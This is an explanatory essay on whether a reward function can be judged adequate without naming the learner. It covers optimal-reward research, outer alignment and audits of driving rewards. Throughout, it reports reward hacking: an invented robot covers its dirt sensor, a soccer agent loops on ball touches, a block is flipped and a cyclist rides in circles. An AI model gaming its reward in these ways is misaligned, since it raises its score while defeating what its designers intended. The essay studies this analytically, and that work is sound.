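# Whether a reward function can be judged adequate without naming the learner, the training budget and the strength of the optimizer

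## The reward, the designer's objective and the learner

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program to make a sequence of decisions. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make actions that lead to more reward more likely. Engineers have trained game players, robot controllers and language models this way. Someone has to supply the reward function, the rule that turns events into these numbers, and this is much of what makes reinforcement learning difficult to apply.

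The usual way to judge a reward function is to train on it and look at the resulting behavior. However, the same reward function can produce good behavior with one algorithm, network or computing budget and nothing useful with another, and a stronger learner may find a way to score highly that the designer never intended. Researchers therefore disagree about whether this test measures a property of the reward alone or of the reward together with whatever trains on it.

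### States, actions and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the learner takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and emits a reward. The move may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A policy is a rule that gives the learner's action in each state, or its probability of taking each action.

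The learning algorithm is separate from the policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the algorithm as a function that maps experience (observations, actions and rewards) to the policy's parameters. The designer's intentions are not an input to this function, so they can affect the policy only through the reward or through choices about the learner and its environment.

The quantity to maximize is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

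G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, Dai (2022) interprets it either as interest, which makes early rewards worth more, or as a chance of 1 − γ at every step that the process stops and gives no further reward. A γ of 0.99 slightly favors speed. Murphy calculates that a final reward of 1 is then worth 0.86 if the learner needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17.

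Discounting can change what counts as good behavior even when the reward function stays the same. In another of Murphy's examples, a learner in a row of cells gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal at one end and nothing anywhere else. From the middle cell, with γ = 0.9, a step toward the goal is worth 0.9 and a step away is worth about 0.73, because the learner can still turn round and arrive later. With γ = 1, both steps are worth 1, so arriving sooner doesn't increase the return. With γ = 0, both are worth 0, because the goal is more than one step away.

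This makes the discount factor hard to classify. Engineers often tune it along with an algorithm's other settings, but it changes which policies are best, and Murphy leaves both it and the reward for the designer to choose. Changing the discount factor in an experiment therefore changes the goal as well as the learner.

### What the designer wants and what the learner receives

U is the measure by which the designer judges behavior, and R is the signal the learner trains on. They can be the same, as when a designer who wants a program to win at chess rewards it for winning. More often, U is a matter of the designer's judgment, and R is a stand-in that a computer can evaluate at every step.

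Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) formalize this separation in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They start from preferences between histories, which are whole sequences of observations and actions, and they allow the designer, who holds these preferences, to be distinct from the agent that learns. The preferences do not refer to the environment or to an algorithm. If they satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice (the designer can compare any two prospects, has no circular preferences, and so on), a classical theorem supplies a function that ranks prospects as the designer does, which justifies writing U as a number. The theorem leaves the scale and zero point of U arbitrary, so it is meaningless to ask whether a U of 6 is more than an R of 5.

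Bowling and colleagues need a further axiom to obtain a reward that depends only on the latest step. The axiom concerns how much a difference between two histories still counts when the same step is added to the start of both. If a designer's preferences violate it, no such reward can express their objective exactly, so R and U can differ even when the designer has made no mistake.

People write some reward functions by hand and train others as networks that take in a record of what happened and output a score. Murphy describes MineCLIP, a reward model for the video game Minecraft that handles goals in plain English, such as shearing a sheep to obtain wool. Because a single frame may not show whether the player has done that, MineCLIP takes the last several frames and the text of the goal, and scores how well they match. It learned to do this from a large collection of videos paired with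 text. Other reward models learn from human feedback, such as people's choices between two examples of behavior. The learner uses a learned model's score as R, just as it would use the output of a hand-written function.

Now the test itself. Take a reward R, a learner L and a training budget B. The learner is the whole package of algorithm, settings, network and starting weights, and the budget is the number of steps or samples, or the amount of compute, that it may spend. Training produces a policy, L(R, B), and the designer scores it. The behavioral verdict on R is that score:

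verdict on R = U(L(R, B))

R is one of three things in this expression that can vary. The environment is a fourth, though it is usually left implicit, and chance is a fifth. Murphy warns that results in reinforcement learning can vary so much that it is hard to draw valid conclusions from an experiment, so a useful judgment of R needs an average over several runs.

The verdict on a learned reward can depend on which policy is used to test it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers have mostly judged a learned reward by the policy that trained alongside it. In their experiments, some finished rewards could not train a new policy from scratch, and they conclude that such rewards do not capture the intended behavior. One could also say that the verdict changed when the learner's starting point changed. The comparison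 does not isolate the starting point, though, because the original policy had also learned from earlier versions of the reward.

A reward function that computes the wrong thing can also produce good behavior. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examines a reward model for a simple world in which reaching a goal block should score 1. When the researchers added a second goal block, the model's output fell to about 0 even though the agent had just reached one of the two. Reward models with this kind of fault could still lead to policies much like those from the true reward.

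### Failure to train and exploitation

A reward function can be judged inadequate because the learner cannot learn from it. The classic cause of this failure to train is sparse reward, where R is zero for nearly every state and action, so a learner that has not yet reached the goal gets no guidance from the reward. Murphy introduces the problem by remarking that a correct reward function is not always easy to optimize.

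*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) builds that distinction into its definitions. It calls a reward "correct" if the policy that maximizes it is the designer's target policy. Of about ten million random reward functions, 5,000 were correct, and the experimenters ran Q-learning (a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action) on these for 10,000 steps. They scored ease of learning by counting the steps at which the learner's preferred action matched the target. Total reward would have been a poor measure, because a reward function can have higher numbers everywhere without encouraging the target behavior any better.

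Exploitation, or reward hacking, is a different failure: the learner raises R in ways that lower U. (Textbooks also use "exploitation" for the harmless practice of choosing the action that looks best so far instead of exploring others. That sense plays no part in what follows.)

Sparse reward can cause training to fail. The common remedy is shaping, which adds reward for signs of progress, but the agent can exploit the added reward. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch and release it repeatedly instead of trying to win the match. One form of shaping avoids this. The designer assigns every state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Suppose Φ is 1 when the agent is in contact with the ball and 0 otherwise. Touching the ball then adds γ. Letting go one step later subtracts 1, which discounting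 reduces to γ, so the loop earns nothing. Over a whole run the additions sum to a constant, so the best policies remain the best. The speed of learning can still change. Dai explains this through the worst-case expected cost of getting from one state to another, and proves that shaping changes that cost by at most a factor of two.

Exploitation can occur without any defect in the learner. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a theorem about a three-state example in which a reward model fitted to ideal data equals the long-run value of each state, up to a constant. The model therefore rewards being well placed to earn the true reward, as if that were the goal. When the example's two parameters are ε = 0.1 and M = 10, the best policy earns an average true reward of 0.75 per step, while the policy that maximizes the learned reward earns −1. A better optimizer would not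 help, because that policy already maximizes the learned reward.

Failed training and exploitation both give low U, so U alone will not always distinguish them. R usually will, because it is also low when training fails, at least compared with what the reward function offers, but rises as U falls during exploitation.

### A cleaning robot

In an invented example, a cleaning robot can idle, tidy, tidy fast, or cover its dirt sensor so that the room appears clean. The designer's objective U and two candidate rewards, R and S, score these four behaviors as follows.

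| Behavior | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tidy | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Tidy fast | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Cover the dirt sensor | 1 | 10 | 0 |

R follows the designer's ranking closely for the first three behaviors but badly misranks the last. S identifies the designer's favorite behavior but does not rank the others.

Two learners train on these rewards. The weak learner starts at idle and looks only at the next behavior in the list. It moves there if the reward is higher and otherwise stays at idle. It cannot perform the sensor trick. The strong learner compares all four behaviors and chooses the one with the highest reward.

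Under R, the weak learner moves from idle (0) to tidy (6) to tidy fast (8) and stops there, for a U of 9. Under S, it fails to train because idle and tidy both earn 0, so it stays idle, with a U of 0. The strong learner goes directly to tidy fast under S, for a U of 9. Under R, it exploits the reward by covering the sensor, which raises R from 8 at tidy fast to 10 but lowers U from 9 to 1.

| | Trained on R | Trained on S |
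|---|---|---|
| Weak learner | Tidy fast, U = 9 | Idle, U = 0 |
| Strong learner | Cover the sensor, U = 1 | Tidy fast, U = 9 |

A designer who tests with the weak learner will prefer R, and one who tests with the strong learner will prefer S, even though both run the experiment correctly.

Smaller changes also alter the verdict. If the weak learner has a budget of one move instead of two, R yields only ordinary tidying, with a U of 6. If it starts at tidy instead of idle, S works perfectly, because S gives the next behavior on the list 1 and tidy 0. In each case, the result depends on the set of reachable policies, those a given learner can arrive at within its budget. Only one of the two learners can reach the sensor trick, although it has the same place in the table for both.

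### Three views of the reversal

One view is that adequacy is always relative to a learner. R is a good reward for the weak robot and S for the strong one, and neither can be called better without specifying which robot will train. The opposing view is that misspecification depends only on the reward and the designer's objective, so R was misspecified all along and the weak learner was too limited to reveal it. A third view is that a reward is adequate up to some amount of optimization, so R is adequate for a search that stops at tidying fast but not for one that gets as far as the sensor.

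Experiments could settle some of their disagreements, such as whether changing the algorithm or settings turns a good verdict on a fixed reward into a bad one outside invented examples, whether one language model can learn from a reward that another cannot, and whether stronger optimizers exploit rewards that weaker ones do not. Even complete data would not settle whether "misspecified" has a definite meaning before anyone names the learner, or how much a reward's success with today's learner should count when a more capable one is about to train on it.

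## The view that a reward is good only for a given learner

The cleaning robot example showed that different rewards can suit weak and strong learners. Researchers around Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis at the University of Michigan developed the strongest form of this view in a series of papers from about 2010. In these papers, the designer knows U exactly and could give it to the agent as its reward. The researchers argue that this is often a mistake when the agent is limited, and that the right reward depends on what the agent is bad at.

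### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, begin with animals. Evolution selects for offspring, yet animals also find food, play and exploration rewarding, and under some conditions hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat. A creature whose only reward was offspring would have very little feedback to learn from. Singh and colleagues therefore treat the choice of reward as an optimization problem, which applies to an engineer as well as to evolution:

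R* = arg max_{R ∈ ℛ} E_{M ~ P} E_{h ~ ⟨L(R), M⟩} [U(h)]

Here ℛ is the set of reward functions under consideration, and M is an environment drawn from a distribution P. L(R) is the learner with reward R, h is the history of its interaction with M, and U(h) is the designer's score for that history. R* is the reward function in ℛ that gives this learner the highest average U(h) over environments drawn from P.

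R enters the formula only through the behavior it produces and is never compared directly with U, so R* may look nothing like U. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) points out that the set of optimal rewards therefore depends on the agent, the environment and the designer's objective together. The formula also evaluates behavior over the learner's whole life, including its early mistakes, whereas the behavioral verdict defined earlier evaluates only the policy at the end of training.

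As long as ℛ includes the designer's own reward (U delivered step by step), R* cannot do worse than that reward. Whether it does better depends on the agent. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives the example of a chess program that might learn faster with an extra reward for taking the opponent's queen, even though the designer cares only about winning. In another example, which he borrows from economics, many people stay afraid of a snake after someone tells them it is harmless. A general fear of snakes may serve people better than a fear of only the dangerous ones, because they sometimes misidentify snakes and a mistake can be fatal. An animal that never misidentified a snake wouldn't need the general fear.

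### Six kinds of agent

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) separate an agent's reward from its other settings, such as its learning rate or how far ahead it plans. They combine two ways of choosing the reward with three ways of choosing the settings, which gives six agents.

| | Settings the designer favors | Best settings within the designer's limits | Best settings with no limits |
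|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | A | B | C |
| Reward chosen to maximize U | D | E | F |

Agent A is what engineers usually build. B has the same reward but the best settings that the designer's resources allow, and C has the best settings possible in principle. For D, E and F, the designer also chooses whichever reward leads to the highest U.

Moving right or down in this table only adds options, so the best achievable U cannot fall. The most important comparison is between B and E, because both respect the same limits. Sorg and colleagues claim that E does strictly better in many environments, which means that a well-chosen reward recovers some of the performance lost to the limits. They recommend that designers often give limited agents goals that differ from the designers' own, and that they choose those goals according to the agents' particular limits.

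Finding B or E would require searching every combination of settings that the training budget allows, which is intractable. The experiments therefore compare A with an approximation of D, holding the settings fixed and changing only the reward. This is a reasonable substitute, but if A's settings are poor, a new reward will seem more valuable than it would be for a well-tuned agent.

Sorg and colleagues also conjecture that the advantage disappears for unbounded agents. They write that "E and F" perform equally well, which looks like a slip, because E is still limited. Their reason is that an unbounded agent can already maximize U when the designer gives it U as its reward, which is a reason to expect no gap between C and F. Sorg's dissertation states this version of the claim as fact, using different letters. The claim is close to a truism, because if the unlimited set contains every possible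 way of acting, it contains the best one, and no reward can improve on that.

### Experiments with limited agents

In the first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. One worm sits at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. U is the number of worms eaten per step, and the designer's reward is 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise. The bird sees the whole grid, learns a model of what its actions do, and chooses an action by looking d steps ahead. From the worst position, it must look 8 steps ahead to find any reward. A bird that looks only 3 steps ahead and is far from the worm predicts a reward of 0 for every action, so it picks one at random.

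The alternative rewards add a bonus for actions that the bird has not taken recently:

R = β₁ · [ate a worm] + β₂ · (1 − 1/c)

The bracket is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this state. The term 1 − 1/c is 0 when c is 1, 0.5 when c is 2 and 0.9 when c is 10. A positive β₂ makes the bird search the corridors systematically.

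Sorg and colleagues looked for the best β₁ and β₂ separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9, then ran each bird for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials. At depth 0 the bird ignores its reward and moves at random, so no reward helps. From depth 8 the designer's reward already leads to optimal behavior, so no other reward helps. At the depths in between, the best reward greatly improved performance, in some cases by at least as much as planning two steps further ahead would have.

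The conjecture is right about the endpoint here, but the benefit peaked at an intermediate depth rather than shrinking steadily, so a somewhat more capable agent can gain more from a special reward than a very weak one. The bonus also rewards the bird for exploring, which is only a means to eating worms. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives reason to worry about what a stronger optimizer would do with such a reward.

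This experiment is weaker evidence that different limits require different rewards. Sorg and colleagues compared the best reward at each depth with the designer's reward, but not with the best reward from another depth, so a single exploration bonus might have worked equally well for all the short-sighted birds.

The second experiment keeps the same grid, but the bird can now see a worm only on its own square. It also knows its location and whether it is hungry, and it can plan any number of steps ahead.

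| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 |

Over 200,000 steps, the bird with the designer's reward eats fewer than two worms on average. A bird that acts at random eats about 1,200, and the bird with the best reward eats about 14,900. Planning makes the bird with the designer's reward do worse because its model treats what the bird sees now as complete information. Singh and colleagues, describing the same world, explain that the model predicts food wherever the bird has found it before, so the bird gets stuck. The best reward overcomes this by giving the exploration bonus a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. The bird with this reward still scores only about 65% as much as the unbounded agent, which remembers where it has looked since its last meal.

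I think this is the most persuasive result for the learner-relative view, because the failed reward contains no error.

 It pays exactly what the designer wants, and this bird would still do better by moving at random.

Potential-based shaping would not help the bird, because it would preserve the policy that the bird's faulty model rates best, and that policy gets the bird stuck. Singh and colleagues argue more generally that preserving the optimal policy is of limited use to an agent that cannot reach it. Such an agent may need a reward that changes its behavior permanently.

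Two further worlds suggest that a reward can fit an agent's weakness and not just one environment. In the first, the agent cannot tell apart two squares inside a dark room. In the second, a fan blows it away from the worm. The agent's model is wrong about that part of each grid, and with the designer's reward it keeps trying to get through. The best rewards penalize it for visiting places where its predictions have been poor, so it takes a detour. In the dark-room world, the agent scored 0.0138 worms per step with the designer's reward, 0.0895 with the reward optimized for that world and 0.0896 with the reward optimized for the windy world. In the windy world, it scored 0.0335 with the designer's reward, 0.0806 with that world's best reward and 0.0782 with the dark-room reward. Sorg and colleagues call this evidence small and preliminary, and both worlds also have the same easy remedy, since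 a detour works in each.

The last experiment uses a standard test problem, the acrobot, in which a two-link arm has to swing its tip above a line. U is higher when the arm needs fewer steps to do this 50 times. The learner is a Q-learning agent that divides each dimension of the arm's position and speed into k bins, so k sets how finely it can distinguish situations. The designer's reward is −1 per step, and the alternatives also reward the height of the tip. Rewarding height helped at every resolution except k = 2, where the learner's estimates were too coarse for the extra reward to help.

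That exception supports the learner-relative view, but another result from the acrobot does not, because the best reward was roughly −0.1 + h at every resolution. The learner affected whether a new reward helped but had little effect on which reward was best, at least within this narrow family of rewards.

### The length of the agent's life

Singh and colleagues also include short lifetimes among the limits that a reward can compensate for, but their experiment does not isolate the effect of lifetime. Their agent learns to open boxes and eat the food inside. In one condition it lives for 10,000 steps and food is available throughout. In the other it lives for 20,000 steps and food appears only in the second half. The best rewards for the two conditions differ, though both favor opening boxes, which does not itself count toward U. The food schedule changes along with the lifetime, so either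 could explain the difference.

Sorg's dissertation contains the cleaner test, in which a Q-learning agent moves around a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Eating worms is easy to learn, but to catch a fish the agent must pick up a worm and carry it to the fish without eating it on the way. Sorg searched for the best reward for each agent lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, in increments of 1,000.

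| Lifetime in steps | Best reward found |
|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Small reward for worms, none for fish |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Large reward for worms, large penalty for fish |
| 26,000 and above | Large reward for fish, large penalty for worms |

In the middle range, the agent has time to learn to fish but not enough time left to profit from it. The designer therefore gets the highest U from a reward that punishes eating fish, even though the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm.

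Sorg then compared the best reward for 25,000 steps with the best for 26,000. Under the first reward, the agent soon settles down to eat worms. Under the second, it spends about 12,000 steps learning to fish, then earns U faster and has overtaken the worm-eating agent by step 26,000. For the same learner, which reward is better depends on the number of steps.

Sorg also tried adding a constant to the designer's own reward, which keeps the designer's ranking of outcomes but affects how a Q-learning agent explores early on. Even with the best constant, the designer's reward did worse than the best reward at every lifetime, and the agent did not profitably switch to fish until about 40,000 steps. When the algorithm was set to take random actions more often, the agent had more trouble carrying a worm without eating it, and the best reward favored worms up to longer lifetimes.

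Part of this reversal comes from counting U during learning. With the fishing reward, the agent can fish after about 12,000 steps, so a designer who scored only the finished policy would probably prefer that reward well before 26,000. Sorg treats the lifetime as part of the designer's objective or of the environment, because it can be written either way. The lifetime works as a training budget here only because the agent accumulates U while it learns.

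### Rewards that follow the learner

If the best reward depends on what a learner can do, it may have to change as the learner improves. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, build a procedure on this idea. A teacher has a target policy πᵀ and the original reward R̄. In round k, the teacher looks at the learner's current policy and picks a new reward, and the learner updates its policy with it:

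R_k = arg max_{R ∈ ℛ} I_L(R | R̄, πᵀ, π_{k−1})

π_k = L(π_{k−1}, R_k)

I_L measures how informative a reward is for learner L at its current stage. The adaptive procedure outputs a trained policy, so there is no single final reward function to judge on its own. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) contrasts this procedure with a teacher who designs the reward once, without regard to the learner's current policy. In two small worlds, the adaptive teacher designed separate rewards for three learners that started from different policies.

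The agent can also adjust its own reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, change the reward's parameters during the agent's life in the direction that they estimate will raise U. They also prove that a flexible enough reward can overcome an arbitrarily bad model. Suppose the designer wants the agent's planning to give action a, after observation o, a score of C(o, a). The designer sets

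R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ_{o′} T(o′ | o, a) max_{a′} C(o′, a′)

where T is the agent's model. Planning with T adds back exactly what the formula subtracts, however wrong T is, and the agent ends up with the scores the designer wanted.

However, such a reward encodes a policy, so the designer has to know, or search for, the behavior that the agent was supposed to work out. In an extreme case from Sorg's dissertation, the reward is 0 for the action that some chosen policy would take and −1 for any other action. A planner that looks even one step ahead will follow that policy, whatever its model. At the other extreme, the reward is 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere. The agent then has to find its own way to the goal, so its limitations matter much more. The reward itself therefore partly determines how much a judgment of its adequacy depends on the learner.

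Searching for a reward also uses computing power that could go into a better learner. Bratman and colleagues accounted for this in a slightly larger worm world. When the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, it did better by spending some of that time learning a reward. With more time, it did better by keeping the designer's reward and planning further ahead. Even when computing power is not a concern, a reward tuned to one learner can overfit to it, a problem that Serena Booth and others later studied.

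### Whether a reward states a goal

In the worm experiments, the reward is still a goal in the ordinary sense, because the planner computes which actions lead to the most reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, questions even this view of reward as a goal in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

Turner argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. Turner also distinguishes rewards from utility functions. A utility function expresses how good outcomes are relative to one another, whereas a reward causes changes in a network. Suppose a designer rewards an agent for picking up trash. Turner thinks it is usually better to see the reward as a reinforcement schedule than as a statement of how good it is to have the trash put away. The schedule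 strengthens the parts of the network that recognize trash, seek it out and put it away.

The simplest policy-gradient algorithms make this mechanism easy to see. After the agent takes action a in state s and collects a return G, the algorithm changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = α G ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

where α is the learning rate. The gradient depends on the network and the action it took, while the return sets the size of the change and whether the action becomes more or less likely. An action that the agent never takes contributes nothing, however large its reward. The weak cleaning robot could not cover its sensor, so R could have paid 10 or 10 million for that trick without affecting what it learned. Two networks that start with different habits will likewise try different actions, and the same reward will strengthen different habits in each.

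On this view, the useful question is what a reward will produce in a particular network with particular starting weights, and nobody can answer that without naming the learner. It makes little sense to ask whether the reward specifies the right goal.

The main objection is that Turner's claims cover too few algorithms. According to the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The planners in the worm experiments fit that description because they add up expected reward over the next d steps and choose the action with the highest total. Q-learning is a less clear case, but it also learns to predict future reward and acts on those predictions.

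Other critics reply that few researchers had made the mistake Turner describes, or that more advanced models are more likely to learn goals close to the reward they trained on. A narrower version of his first claim is easier to defend, which is that training selects behavior that scored well, but the resulting policy doesn't necessarily pursue reward or anything else.

The learner-relative view can be right whether or not an agent optimizes its reward. If it does, the worm experiments show that the designer's own reward can still leave it worse off than random behavior. If it does not, a reward's effect depends on the network it changes. However, Singh and colleagues need U to determine which reward is best for a learner, and U does not refer to the learner. A critic can therefore compare R with U without training anything.

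## The view that misspecification does not depend on the learner

The cleaning robot's reward R ranks covering the dirt sensor above tidying fast, and the designer's objective U ranks them the other way round. The table shows this mismatch before any robot has trained. People who treat misspecification as a relation between R and U therefore call R misspecified, however well the weak robot behaves under it. They attribute the weak robot's failure under S to the robot, because S gives its highest reward to the behavior the designer wants most.

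### Reward design and algorithm design

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) distinguish algorithm design from reward design in *Specification gaming*, an essay for DeepMind. Algorithm designers try to build agents that get a lot of reward, whatever the reward is for, while reward designers try to write rewards that capture the intended outcome. In one example, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. This is a success for someone comparing algorithms but a failure for someone who wants stacked blocks. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such failures to misspecification of the task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm".

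They also expect reversals like the cleaning robot's. If a reward is slightly misspecified, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from what the designer intended, while a poorer algorithm misses that solution and stays closer to the intent. Supporters of the learner-relative view would predict the same, but the two sides disagree about when the fault arose. On the DeepMind account, the reward was faulty from the start and the better algorithm exposed the fault.

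Even if misspecification does not depend on the learner, it still depends on the environment. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification. A simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, and they call its task misspecified because the designer made wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics. So the relation is between R and U in a given environment.

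### How closely R and U must agree

Write J_R(π) for the expected return of policy π under R, and J_U(π) for the designer's expected score for the same policy. The weakest reasonable requirement concerns only the best policies:

every π that maximizes J_R also maximizes J_U

We will call this the best-policy test. The word "every" is necessary because a reward of 0 for everything makes all policies optimal. That reward therefore shares an optimal policy with any U, but nobody would call it a good specification.

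The policy-ranking test is stricter and covers bad policies as well as good ones:

J_R(π) > J_R(π′) exactly when J_U(π) > J_U(π′)

In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, the reinforcement learning researcher Brad Knox goes further and requires a perfectly aligned reward function to order probability distributions over outcomes as the human stakeholder does. An outcome here summarizes a trajectory, the complete record of one run. Suppose a reward function gives a car a return of 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, which ranks the three outcomes correctly. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time then has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. That is higher than the return for staying parked, but a sensible person would rather leave the car parked. We can call Knox's requirement the lottery test. A reward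 function R passes it only if its return equals aU + b, where U is the stakeholder's utility and a is positive, because otherwise R would rank some gambles differently from the stakeholder.

A reward that passes the lottery test also passes the other two, since each policy amounts to a lottery over trajectories, but the reverse does not hold. In one of Knox's examples, an agent must reach a goal in a grid as fast as possible, and it gets 0 for each action toward the goal and −1 for any other action. The best policies under this reward are right. But stepping away from the goal and back takes two steps and earns −1 in total, while bumping into a wall twice also takes two steps and earns −2. The designer is indifferent between these two delays, yet the first earns a higher reward. Knox also considers moving the goal, in which case the designer would have to rewrite this reward, whereas a reward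 of −1 per step until the goal would still be correct.

The cleaning robot example needs one more reward function, W, to show all the differences. W gives 0 for idling, 1 for covering the sensor, 2 for tidying and 3 for tidying fast.

| Test | R | S | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Ranking of the four behaviors | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Ranking of lotteries | Fails | Fails | Fails |

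R fails every test because it ranks the sensor trick highest. S fails the ranking of behaviors because it gives 0 to idling, tidying and covering the sensor, which the designer scores at 0, 6 and 1. W has the designer's order but the wrong spacing. A gamble with a 60% chance of tidying fast and a 40% chance of covering the sensor is worth 5.8 to the designer, slightly less than the 6 for ordinary tidying, but W gives the gamble 2.2 and ordinary tidying 2. A robot could carry out this gamble as a policy by choosing at random, so W also fails the policy-ranking test once random policies count. The reward 2U + 3 would pass every test.

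The verdict on R therefore holds unless R and U are compared only over the policies that a particular learner can reach. The verdict on S depends on the definition, which is a problem for anyone who blames the weak robot for its failure under S. The robot got stuck because S does not rank tidying above idling, which is the defect that the policy-ranking test detects.

Recent work mostly favors trajectories. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) defines a human-aligned reward function as one that faithfully reflects intended preferences over trajectories, and it fits the reward's weights to preferences that people state when asked. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) derives the ordering from both the reward and the discount factor, because the same reward can favor different policies at different discount factors.

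Knox uses two discount factors, one that belongs to the problem and one that is a setting of the algorithm, which engineers often lower to make learning stable. With ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, a reward 46 seconds away keeps only 1% of its value. If that γ is part of the problem, the designer has specified that the distant future hardly matters. But if it is a setting of the algorithm, the learner is undervaluing distant rewards, and a poor result is not evidence against the reward function.

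### Outer alignment at the optimum

AI alignment researchers call a version of the best-policy test outer alignment. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Evan Hubinger calls an objective function outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are intent aligned. A model is intent aligned, roughly, if pursuing the goal its behavior points to without mistakes would not lead it to do things people judge to be bad. For reinforcement learning, Hubinger takes perfect training to mean that the model follows the optimal policy in the environment it experiences. Maximizing paperclips fails this test because more data would never make it a good objective.

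Judging a reward at the optimum is attractive because the verdict still holds when someone builds a better learner, even though no real training run reaches it. On this view, R fails even if many weak robots tidy well when trained on it.

The verdict also does not cover how a particular learner will behave. Suppose a reward gives 1 for tidying fast, 0.99 for covering the sensor and 0 for everything else. It passes the best-policy test, but a learner that falls just short of the optimum may well cover the sensor. Hubinger's scheme puts failures that arise after the objective is settled in other categories. For instance, a model that does badly on its training objective in new situations lacks robustness, but this does not make the objective less outer aligned.

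Alex Turner, whose essay on reward and optimization supports the learner-relative view, rejects the whole approach. According to *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Turner objects to a common three-step plan: capture what people want in a loss function (a training objective to minimize), train an AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective. He argues that every step contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If he is right, a reward that fails at the optimum could still be a good tool for training. Hubinger's definition would still be coherent, but achieving outer alignment would matter less.

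### Checking rewards without training

The case for learner-free definitions draws on reward functions from published research. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) aimed to evaluate reward functions independently of the algorithms that would train on them. They reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and studied ten closely. For nine of those ten, they could calculate the returns of two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked.

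Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher return than staying parked. In a lecture, Knox shows how easily this happens. A car that earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and −1 for crashing finishes with 3, while a parked car gets 0.

Knox and colleagues also calculated how much risk each reward function tolerates. They looked for the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns:

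G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

With the returns of 10, 0 and −50 from the earlier example, p is 5/6, so the reward favors driving unless more than one trip in six ends in a crash. If a successful trip is 10 km, that works out at one crash every 55 km. None of the nine published reward functions required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even the most cautious would approve of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

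This is persuasive because all eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the algorithm learned a policy they found satisfactory. The rewards had in effect passed the behavioral test, but a few minutes of arithmetic would have revealed faults that the designers had not noticed from the training runs.

Another of Knox and colleagues' objections to trial and error is that a designer shouldn't change the problem to suit one candidate solution. They allow an exception when watching a trained agent changes the designer's mind about what good performance is. In that case, training provides information about U.

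A practical argument for lenient crash penalties is that if the penalty is too large, a beginner may correctly learn that it is not safe to drive, and never leave its parking space. In the example above, a designer who would accept one crash in a million trips must set the penalty at about 10 million, against a reward of 10 for a success. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer should keep the true penalty in the specification and help the beginner another way, such as with a better starting policy. Another option is to start training with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as driving improves. On the learner-relative view, this would be a series of different rewards, each suited to the learner at that stage, whereas Knox and colleagues describe it as one fixed reward plus temporary help.

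### Potential-based shaping

That reply depends on having a way to help a learner without changing its goal. Careless help can change the goal, as with the soccer agent's bonus for touching the ball. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a real case from 1998: a simulated cyclist given a bonus for riding toward the goal rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

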